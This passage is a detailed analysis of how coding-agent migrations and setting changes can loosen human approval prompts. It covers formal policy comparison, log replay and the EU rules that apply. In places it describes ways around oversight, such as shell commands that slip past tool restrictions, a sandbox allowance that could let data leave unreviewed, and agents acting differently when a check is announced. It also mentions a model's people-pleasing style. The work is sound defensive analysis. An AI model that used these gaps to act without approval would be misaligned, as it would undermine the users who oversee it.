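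*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter response for companies. When a vendor releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the company would suspend the agent, discard its record of normal behavior and reinstate it only after it passes a new validation. The reasoning is sound, because a change made by the vendor may never trigger the company's usual review. But vendors now release models so often that suspending every agent each time would be hard to sustain. A company that pins its models can validate the successor while the old one keeps working, which achieves much the same result with less disruption.

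### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The best-known case of users losing a model they relied on is GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that OpenAI had given about three months' notice for GPT-5. GPT-4o remained available through the API at the time.

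OpenAI said users who wanted GPT-4o back had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off it, and preferred its warmth and conversational style. Some users were strongly attached to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model before OpenAI retired it.

OpenAI justified the decision partly by saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how much people wanted it, because only paying subscribers could select a model. OpenAI also said the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o. Anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as a replacement had to adjust again.

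The case shows that people build working habits around a particular model and that enough complaints can make a vendor reverse a withdrawal. It is weak evidence about oversight, because the interactions were mostly conversations and nobody measured whether users caught fewer mistakes after the change. Users' preference for GPT-4o doesn't mean it was safer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 in the chat interface flattered users less and challenged them more.

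Users also noticed this change quickly because tone is visible in every reply, unlike a missing confirmation prompt. OpenAI's retirement announcement described controls for adjusting ChatGPT's style, warmth and enthusiasm, but these wouldn't help someone whose agent had stopped asking for confirmation before deleting files.

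## Testing whether a migration lets an agent do more without asking

Before a migration, a vendor or an administrator can check in two ways whether the new settings would let an agent do more without asking. A formal comparison uses only the rules and covers every action they could apply to, including ones nobody has tried. A replay runs a log of past actions through the new settings and lists those that get a different decision. It covers only the actions in the log, but it works on any tool that can return a decision.

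### Comparing two sets of rules

Reading old and new rules side by side is unreliable, because one changed line can alter the effect of the others. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the access policy, reloads the page and sees that the information is gone, but she doesn't know what else her edit changed.

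Their program, Margrave, takes both versions of the policy and lists every combination of user, action and resource that gets a different decision. They call this change-impact analysis. In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy. The assistants should handle only internal grades, but a careless edit gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave listed eight newly permitted combinations, four of them involving external grades. An administrator could spot the mistake from that list without first writing down what the policy should forbid.

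Margrave turns each policy into a chart of yes-or-no questions about a request, with a decision at the end of each path. It then merges the two charts so that every path ends in a pair of decisions, such as "not applicable before, permit now". It computed the differences for a real conference-management system's policy in two milliseconds.

Margrave's requests draw on a fixed list of roles, actions and resources, but agents' permission rules contain patterns such as `git *`, which match an unlimited number of commands. AWS had the same problem with wildcards in its cloud permissions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes its solution, Zelkova, which translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Zelkova answers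 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

For a migration, let $\text{Old}(c)$ be true if the old tool runs command $c$ without asking, and $\text{New}(c)$ be true if the successor does. "Ask" and "deny" both count as false. The rules cause no widening if

$$\text{New}(c) \Rightarrow \text{Old}(c) \quad \text{for every command } c.$$

The solver searches for a counterexample, a command $c$ that makes $\text{New}(c)$ true and $\text{Old}(c)$ false. The administrator can read and try out any counterexample the solver finds.

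### A three-rule example

Suppose a developer's old tool applies the first rule that matches a command and her new one applies the last. Real tools do differ in this way. OpenCode lets the last match win, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. The developer copies three rules across unchanged:

```
1. deny   git push --force*
2. ask    git push*
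3. allow  git *
```

Let $F$, $P$ and $G$ be true when a command matches the first, second and third pattern. Every command that matches $F$ also matches $P$, and every command that matches $P$ also matches $G$. The old tool reaches the allow rule only when the first two rules don't match. The new tool applies the allow rule to every Git command, because it comes last:

$$\text{Old} = G \land \lnot P, \qquad \text{New} = G.$$

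The solver therefore needs a command that matches both $G$ and $P$. It might return `git push`, or it might return `git push --force`.

| Command | Old tool, first match | New tool, last match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Runs | Runs | Unchanged |
| `git push` | Asks | Runs | Widening |
| `git push --force` | Blocked | Runs | Widening |

The reverse check, $\text{Old} \Rightarrow \text{New}$, has no exception, so these rules cause no narrowing.

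One counterexample is enough to stop a release, but fixing it can leave others. If the solver returned the force push and the developer moved only the deny rule to the end, ordinary pushes would still run without a prompt, and the solver would return `git push` on the next run. Reversing the order of all three rules fixes both problems, and the solver can then prove that the two tools run the same commands without asking.

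This check misses a change from "deny" to "ask". If the successor asked before a force push instead of blocking it, a user who had stopped reading prompts could approve the push. A second comparison that counts "ask" as true would catch this change.

### Tools that already do this

AWS has sold a version of this check since 2023. *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) presents it as a way for security teams to approve safe policy changes automatically and focus on the rest. In the example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new one omits that condition, so the check returns FAIL. AWS also shows how to run the check on each proposed policy change and post the result as a comment for the reviewer. A company could do the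 same with its agents' permissions file, though it would need a checker that can interpret those rules.

According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the new policy allows no new access, while FAIL means only that it might. The response identifies the statement responsible but doesn't include a sample request, so someone still has to work out what the change would allow.

Cedar, AWS's open-source permission language, has a more precise tool. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes four possible results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive and incomparable, meaning each version allows something the other doesn't. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three that look equivalent to it. The tool classifies them as less permissive, because the new rule against viewing private photos also stops owners from viewing their own. Many agent migrations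 would probably be incomparable.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents directly. A language model writes permissions for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver compares each proposal with the current permissions, and Progent applies it automatically unless it would allow a new tool call. In that case the change needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

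Progent also reduced successful attacks on that benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, but this is weak evidence for the comparison itself. In the main test, every expansion was approved automatically, and the initial permissions alone had already cut the rate to 2.5%. The 6% figure is more relevant to migrations because it suggests that a vendor could ask users about only the widened permissions without asking very often.

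Kiro's move to V3 would have been a good candidate for such a check. A solver can compare regular expressions with wildcards, and AWS already had the technology. The comparison could have caught the allow rules that Kiro's early converter made too broad. It would also have to model everything else V3 does with a command, such as splitting a chain into its parts. If the model of either tool is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real tools.

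Administrators who ask a language model to translate their rules have particular reason to check the result. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model writing Cedar policies directly produced one equivalent to the reference in 66.0% of 200 cases. The rate rose to 89.0% with a system that set the intended behavior in advance and returned errors from Cedar's validator and solver to the model.

### Permissions that run out

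When permissions have usage limits, comparing single actions can miss an increase in what an agent may do. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example with two permissions, which the system tries in order. The first allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. An administrator then changes the first to allow one deletion of either file. Both versions allow a single request to delete either file, so comparing single requests finds no difference. But the new version lets the agent delete A twice, for instance if someone restores it after the first deletion. It also breaks a task that deletes A and then B, because deleting A uses up the only permission that covers B.

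Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that worked before a revision still works after it. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. This check detects narrowing, so a revision that passes can still let an agent do more than before. Raising an agent's limit from one email to two would pass, for example, because every old sequence still works. To detect widening, an administrator has to check whether every sequence the new version allows was also possible before.

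### Replaying a log of past actions

Replay needs no mathematical model of the rules. The administrator records each action the agent proposed, along with the folder it was working in, the settings in force, what the old tool did and how the user answered any prompt. She then gives each action to the successor's permission check without running it. Suppose she replays 1,000 actions and gets these results:

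| Old tool | New tool runs it | New tool asks | New tool blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran it | 780 | 15 | 5 |
| Asked | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Blocked it | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The new tool is more permissive than the old one on 122 actions and stricter on 20. She should start with the two actions that the old tool blocked and the new one runs. The other 120 no longer need approval, and they may take less time to review than 120 different actions would, because most could be the same test command.

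Replay has already caught serious mistakes in the other direction, where a rule blocks actions it should allow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into fixed rules. One policy told a telephone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. A check of the rule's structure found nothing wrong, but when the rule was replayed over old conversations in which the agent had completed its task, it refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

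Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, replayed recorded runs of medical-records agents through an automatically translated hospital policy. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, the new rules stopped all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their translation covers more of the policy than an earlier hand-coded version. They may be right, but a rule that blocked every change would also have stopped all 89. One of the rules that fired most often required confirmation before a change, and replaying recorded runs can't show whether agents working under that rule would have asked for confirmation.

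### How much a clean replay proves

Suppose a replay finds no widening at all. If the true share of widened actions is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent, representative actions is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The administrator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For larger samples, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of actions.

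| Actions replayed, none widened | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even a 1% limit may be too high, because an agent that takes 500 actions a day could run five of them without a prompt the user used to get. The limit is also an average over all actions, so it can miss rare, severe ones. If one action in 10,000 deletes a production database, a sample of 300 actions has only about a 3% chance of including one.

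Real logs are usually weaker evidence than the formula implies, because actions from the same session resemble one another. If the 300 actions came from ten sessions, it is safest to count sessions instead of actions. Finding no widening in ten independent sessions shows only that fewer than about 26% of sessions contain any.

A bigger log helps, but writing the dangerous cases by hand is more efficient. A short list could include a force push, a read of a password file, an upload to an unknown server and a deletion outside the project, each written in several ways. With fixed rules, one trial of each is enough. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes testing more general properties, such as that no later layer can turn a refusal into an approval. Its examples of failure include a script that overrides a deny rule and an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny. The paper also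 reports that its own harness should decide every refusal before the approval mode and other layers take effect, but doesn't yet do so.

### What the log leaves out

A log also can't always show what would have happened next, because if the user refused an action in the old tool, the action never ran and its result is unknown. If she approved it, the log contains the result, and the successor would probably have reached the same point without the prompt.

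Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out in *AGENT-RISK* when a log can settle such questions. A log is enough when the new settings make the same decisions as the old ones. It is also enough when the new settings would end the run, provided the log records whether any harm happened before that point and the company has decided how to count a stopped run. It generally isn't enough when the agent would carry on differently, which includes most cases where a looser tool replaces a stricter one. They recommend recording runs under the loosest settings that are safe, then replaying stricter ones. A vendor could do this by turning prompts off in a disposable test environment and running the same log through both the old and new settings.

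Their experiment tested two new safety checks that refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to judge either check, because it contained no refusals. To fill this gap, they restored saved copies of the environment from the moments when each check would have refused a command, and let the agent continue from there. This method led to the same decisions as live tests with half as many calls to the agent.

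### Commands, reviewers and new behavior

Command rules match the text of a command, so a proof about them doesn't cover everything the command can do. In the three-rule example, `git -C ../website push --force` matches the allow rule but not the ask or deny rule. Both tools therefore run the force push without asking, and the comparison correctly shows no change. Zhong and colleagues counted 77 reports in which shell commands got around restrictions on an agent's built-in tools. A comparison of the file rules alone would miss these bypasses.

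*Flowsh* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do before it runs, because its effects depend on where and when it runs. It instead tracks the data a command reads while it is running. An administrator can borrow the idea by running logged commands in disposable copies of a project, once under each tool's sandbox, and comparing which files changed and which servers the commands tried to reach.

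Testing the effects of an agent's actions also catches restrictions that are lost between components. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy that limits whom an agent may email and what it may send. The system then issues the agent a credential that grants permission to send mail but omits those limits. The mail service checks the credential correctly and accepts a message that the policy forbids.

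An automated reviewer has no rules for a solver to compare, but a formal check can still cover actions that never reach the reviewer, such as edits inside the project in Claude Code's auto mode. Testing the actions that do reach it takes repeated trials. If the reviewer approves a particular dangerous command one time in ten, five trials have a 59% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval. The results are no longer reliable once the vendor changes the reviewer. In *NOMOS*, Yu and colleagues note that an earlier system, which used a model to check actions against a policy, performed worse after a change of model.

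The new agent may also attempt things that the old one never did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock replay", which gives the new model the tool results recorded from the old one's run and compares the two models' conclusions step by step. *Chronicle* (2026) lets developers run chosen steps live and take the rest from the recording. These methods take few resources and are repeatable, but a recording has no result for an action the old agent never took. If the old agent edited files with its editing tool and the new one writes a Python script instead, someone has to run the script to see what it does.

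A better test for new behavior is to give the successor the same tasks in a disposable environment and check its actions against the old tool's settings. This comparison shows widening even for actions the old agent never attempted. An administrator has to do this while she still has a working copy of the old tool. She also shouldn't tell the agent which permission check she is testing, because Zhao and colleagues found that when they announced the check, the agent's behavior in test runs was a misleading guide to its behavior in live use.

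## How vendors announce and document migrations

Users can test a successor against the old tool only while they have access to both, and the vendor decides how long that lasts. Google gave most individual users of Gemini CLI 30 days, and AWS is giving users of Amazon Q Developer's editor plugins a year. Cursor changed its name on the day of the announcement. None of these notices prominently mentioned approval prompts, although each move can change when some users are asked for approval.

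### Google: 30 days and an incomplete successor

Google announced the move from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI on 19 May 2026 in *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026), a post on its developer blog. Antigravity CLI was available the same day, and Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on 18 June, so consumer users had a month to run the two side by side.

Google openly said that Antigravity CLI would not have "1:1 feature parity right out of the gate" with Gemini CLI, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*. Google listed some features it had kept: skills, hooks, sub-agents, and extensions, which became plugins. A user who had written a safety check as a hook had some reason to expect it to carry over. The list did not include approval modes or permission rules, so anyone who relied on a prompt before each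 edit had to check a separate migration guide or try the tool.

The listed benefits of Antigravity CLI include running several agents in the background while the user keeps working in the terminal. This change affects oversight, because someone who used to supervise one agent by watching its output can't watch three in the same way.

Businesses with Standard or Enterprise licences kept Gemini CLI, and FOSS Force (2026) quotes Google's promise to keep supplying them with new models and updates. Google had removed only the option to sign in with a Google account, so individuals who paid for an API key could also keep the tool and its old approval modes.

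### AWS: a year, with the newest models elsewhere

AWS gave 12 months' notice that support for the Q Developer plugins would end on 30 April 2027. It closed new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 but lets existing Pro subscribers add colleagues. It will release critical bug fixes until support ends, and the plugins' marketplace pages have a notice directing users to Kiro. The change does not affect Q Developer in the AWS console, on the AWS website, or in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

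Neither the announcement nor AWS's documentation notice, *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*, covers approvals. The notice says "everything you rely on today" is available in Kiro, then lists inline suggestions, chat and code generation. A user who relies on being asked before a command runs could easily take "everything" to include those approval prompts.

Kiro's *Migrating from Amazon Q Developer* comes closest to a statement about permissions in one row of a feature table, which shows that Kiro has allow and deny lists for terminal commands and the old plugins didn't. Users moving from those plugins therefore have no command rules to translate, and the lists could give them more control than before. But the page doesn't explain which commands Kiro runs when the lists are empty, which is what a new user most needs to know.

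How much carries over depends on the editor. Kiro's own editor offers to import a VS Code user's settings, extensions and keyboard shortcuts. JetBrains users install Kiro CLI and connect it to their editor, so the CLI's permission rules presumably apply to them. Visual Studio and Eclipse users get no plugin and must either switch editors or work in a terminal alongside their existing editor, so the move replaces the whole interface they used to supervise the agent.

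### Cursor: a new name in November, new approvals in May

SpaceXSI, which has owned Cursor since August 2026, announced the new name on 30 November. The only deadline is 7 December, when people who call the agent from Slack, GitHub, Linear or Jira have to write `@Build` instead of `@Cursor`. Cornelißen notes that the announcement does not specify what will happen to `@Cursor`. If it stops working, a team whose template tags `@Cursor` to check every code change could lose that check without deciding to. Scripts that call the `agent` command should keep running.

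Cornelißen reports no change to approval defaults and mentions permissions only when describing a command that imports settings from Claude Code. For people who used Cursor's editor, this is consistent with a change of name. Users of Grok Build's existing terminal tool have more to check. According to xAI's *Permissions* (2026), a manual page from July, the tool asked for approval by default before doing anything the user hadn't already allowed. It now runs on Cursor's agent foundation, and Cursor recommends a looser default.

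According to the change log in Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor deprecated a mode called Ask Every Time in version 3.5, on 22 May 2026, so new users could no longer choose it. A week later, in version 3.6, it introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. Under Auto-review, Cursor runs commands on the user's allowlist immediately, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier.

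Cursor presented the change as good news in *Auto-review Run Mode*: "You can now let your agent run longer with fewer interruptions!" This is accurate, and the post mentions fewer approval prompts. But a team that prepared carefully for the November rename and skipped the May change log would have missed this change, which mattered more for oversight.

By 1 December Cursor's list of models no longer included any from OpenAI, which had ended its contract in August. Existing subscribers can keep their plans, but on the new plans Claude and Gemini cost extra from the first request. This gives people a reason to switch to Grok, and a different model may check with the user less often. Even Cursor's support staff can't reverse a move to a new plan.

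### The notices compared

| Migration | Notice | Exempt | Approval changes mentioned | Carried over | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI | 30 days | Business licences | Not among the retained features | Skills, hooks, sub-agents, extensions | Paid API key |
| Q Developer plugins to Kiro | 12 months | AWS console, website and chat apps | No | VS Code profile, on request | Until 30 April 2027 |
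| Cursor to Grok Build | None for the name, 7 days for the tag | Nobody | None reported | Editor, sessions, scripts, existing plans | None for the name |
| Cursor's Auto-review | Announced on release | Teams with a fixed mode | Yes, as a benefit | Existing mode, until the user switches | Change the setting |
| Claude Code to auto mode | Blog post and one-time notice | People with a default already set | Yes, in the title | Rules, with broad allows suspended | Change the setting |
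| Kiro CLI to V3 | Preview before the switch | Machines that can't run V3 | Yes, in the migration guide | Rules, through a converter | `--v2`, for now |

Longer notice did not mean better information. AWS gave users the most time but told them nothing about approvals. Anthropic gave its users little time to prepare, but it put the change in the headline, published its reasons and explained how to choose another default. Anthropic's notice is more useful to a user who wants to keep her approval prompts, because changing the setting takes a minute once she knows about it.

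Vendors tend to mention changes to approval prompts when those changes are a selling point. Anthropic and Cursor, for example, both described having fewer prompts as an improvement. When one product replaces another, the announcement covers models, prices and new features, and users have to compare the two products' manuals to find out how approvals differ.

### The case for short notice and a single product

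Google argued that developers now need several agents working together, which requires terminal and desktop tools to share a common base. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* quotes Google as wanting to serve them by "pouring our energy into a single product". Antigravity's terminal and desktop versions use the same harness, so an improvement to one can reach the other.

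Retiring the old tool can be good for safety. A flaw in a permission check then needs one repair instead of two, and users don't have to learn two sets of rules. Keeping old versions secure also takes work. Gemini CLI had a critical bug whose fix, The Register warned, might break automated pipelines. The longer a vendor supports an old agent, the more security fixes it has to make, and skipping them exposes users to attack.

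But the argument justifies having a single product better than it justifies a 30-day deadline. Google still maintains Gemini CLI for businesses, so it has to fix the program's security flaws anyway. If individuals had stayed for another six months, Google would mostly have had to pay for the computing power to serve them. That may have been expensive with so many free users, but it isn't a security reason. The reasons Google gave concerned how developers work, not an urgent flaw in the old tool.

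In *Is it possible to keep gemini-cli without merging it with antigravity-cli?*, a paying subscriber complained that Gemini CLI had let people configure whatever they wanted, while Antigravity CLI made basic things difficult and used up its allowance in 30 to 60 minutes. The Register's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* describes similar anger about usage limits, and accusations that Google had used volunteers' contributions to improve a closed-source product.

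The loss of open code matters most for oversight. Anyone can read and change the code that decides when Gemini CLI prompts the user, which Google has left public under the same licence. Antigravity CLI is closed, so its users have to rely on the manual and their own tests to learn when it prompts. This makes a short notice period harder to defend, since testing takes longer than reading the code.

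Even when a vendor can't give users more time to migrate, it can inform them better. Its engineers are best placed to list the actions that will stop triggering a prompt, and the list would fit on one page.

### Ways to preserve continuity

Each of the usual methods protects something different:

| Method | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long notice | Time to test and plan | The successor may change before the deadline |
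| Running both versions | A fallback and a direct comparison | The two sets of settings can drift apart |
| Compatible names | Scripts and habits | The same name can have a new effect |
| Converter with a report | Stored rules | It misses safeguards it can't translate |
| Asking for consent again | The user's awareness of the change | People may accept without reading |
| Administrator policy | A common minimum for a company | Most individuals don't have one |

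AWS's long notice shows the first weakness, which is that early test results can go out of date. A company that tested Kiro CLI in June 2026 would normally have tested the V2 harness, but V3 has since become the default. Its results may be wrong by the time it moves its last JetBrains users in April 2027. A year's notice is still much better than a month's, provided the company repeats its tests near the end.

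Asking users for consent again works only if the question is clear. In *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux describes choosing Cursor's Allowlist mode, which asks before running any command that isn't on the list. The next approval prompt included a box labeled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked. When he approved the command, Cursor also changed his run mode for all later work. A Cursor employee replied that the box was an "intentional nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

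Another user, on a July version, thought the setting under *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* was failing to save because it kept returning to Auto-review. The cause was the same box, which took effect whenever the user pressed Enter to approve a command. An approval prompt is a very bad place for such a question, because people answer it quickly while thinking about the command. Kiro's offer at startup to switch to V3 was fairer, because it was separate from any command awaiting approval.

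The employee also reassured Boudreaux that Auto-review wouldn't let the agent send stolen passwords to arbitrary websites. That is mostly right, since the sandbox blocks most of the network and the classifier reviews commands that need more access. But the sandbox allows all of `googleapis.com` by default, and anyone can rent storage there, so a command could in principle send data to that storage without a prompt or a review.

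Administrator policies survive updates better than settings on individual laptops, but they can override a developer's more cautious settings. If a team defines its own Auto-review instructions, Cursor ignores the instructions in the user's and project's files. A developer who had told Cursor to ask before every AWS command loses that instruction unless the team's version includes it.

Blocking a model for unrelated reasons can instead increase the number of approval prompts. Cursor's Auto-review classifier runs on small models, including Claude Haiku, and a company that blocks Haiku can disable Auto-review for its staff. They then use Allowlist, which generally prompts them more often. An administrator who blocks Haiku to control costs might not expect the extra prompts.

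### Compatible names with different effects

Compatible names are the method most likely to mislead, because they keep everything working even when the meaning changes. Cursor advises people who miss Ask Every Time to use Allowlist with an empty list "for the same behavior". That seems right when the sandbox is off, but when it is on, Allowlist can run supported shell commands in the sandbox without asking. Cursor also folded another old mode, Run in Sandbox, into Allowlist, so the name now covers two behaviors that used to have separate names. A user following the advice also needs to check the sandbox switch.

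A stored setting can also affect more than its name suggests. The forum report *Bug* describes a user who filled in `terminalAllowlist`, expecting it to list trusted terminal commands. The setting also forced the agent's whole run mode to Allowlist and disabled Auto-review, which narrowed what the agent could do without asking.

Importing rules from another company's tool is riskier. Grok Build's `/import-claude` command copies permissions, hooks and other settings from Claude Code. Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in auto mode, which suspends their old rule allowing every command that begins with `python`. xAI's July manual doesn't describe any such suspension in Grok Build. According to the manual, an explicit allow rule approves even commands the tool considers dangerous, such as `git push`. If the import copies the developer's rule and the current version still works this way, Grok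 Build's agent will be able to run any Python script without asking.

The July manual also describes only allow and deny rules, so a developer whose Claude Code settings include an ask rule for `git push` should check whether the import changed it to deny, changed it to allow or dropped it. Cornelißen advises users to review the imported permissions.

Old setting names can also remain in a configuration file. Grok Build's terminal tool accepted the earlier setting `yolo = true`, which approves everything, but gave priority to the newer `permission_mode` if both were present. A user with both lines and `permission_mode` set to `ask` would get prompts. If she later deleted the `permission_mode` line because `ask` was the default anyway, `yolo = true` would take effect and turn off most prompts.

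### EU consumer law

The most specific legal duties on changing a digital service come from the EU's Directive 2019/770, on contracts for digital content and services. It protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Article 19 covers changes to a continuing service that go beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, so an ordinary security fix is normally outside it. The vendor may make such a change if:

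- the contract allows it and gives a valid reason
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the vendor informs the consumer clearly and comprehensibly.

If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the vendor must also explain the change reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving that information or of the change itself, whichever is later. The consumer loses this right if the vendor lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and it still conforms to the contract.

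A student in Spain who paid for Google AI Pro partly to use Gemini CLI for a hobby could argue that Google's removal of that part of her subscription was more than a minor loss. The paid API key wouldn't defeat her claim, because it costs extra. Google could answer that Antigravity does the same job and that the rest of the plan was unaffected. Under the directive's recitals, the test is objective and based on what is normal for services of that type, so her own attachment to the old tool wouldn't decide the case. The recitals also exclude cases where the two sides conclude a new contract for a new version.

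Claude Code users can undo the change of default by restoring Manual mode for free, so they probably have no right to end the contract over it, though Anthropic still has to inform them clearly. Users have a better argument for ending the contract when a vendor removes an option entirely, as with Codex's `untrusted` policy. They would have to show that losing those prompts harmed their use of the service, and OpenAI could reply that most users find fewer prompts an improvement. No court appears to have decided such a case.

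A successful claim would end the contract and recover money for the unused period, but it wouldn't bring the old prompts back. Most coding agents do professional work, which the directive doesn't cover unless a member state has extended its rules. Large companies can negotiate notice periods and set administrator policies, but a freelance developer usually has neither that bargaining power nor consumer protection.

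The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019, in the *Planet49* case, that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent to tracking cookies. That reasoning concerns privacy and doesn't directly govern who approves an agent's commands. A ticked box such as Cursor's doesn't break any equally specific rule, although general rules against misleading consumers might apply.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit. Writing software isn't a listed area, so the requirement doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, however it handles approval. It could cover the same agent if a company used it to rank job applicants.

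Article 14 requires such a system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a confirmation prompt before each action, so a system with automated review could comply. But if a company had relied on those prompts as its oversight measure and a migration removed them, it would need another measure.

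*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the duties only after a significant change in their design. A company that moves an applicant-ranking agent to a new harness in 2028 may therefore bring a previously exempt system under the oversight rules.
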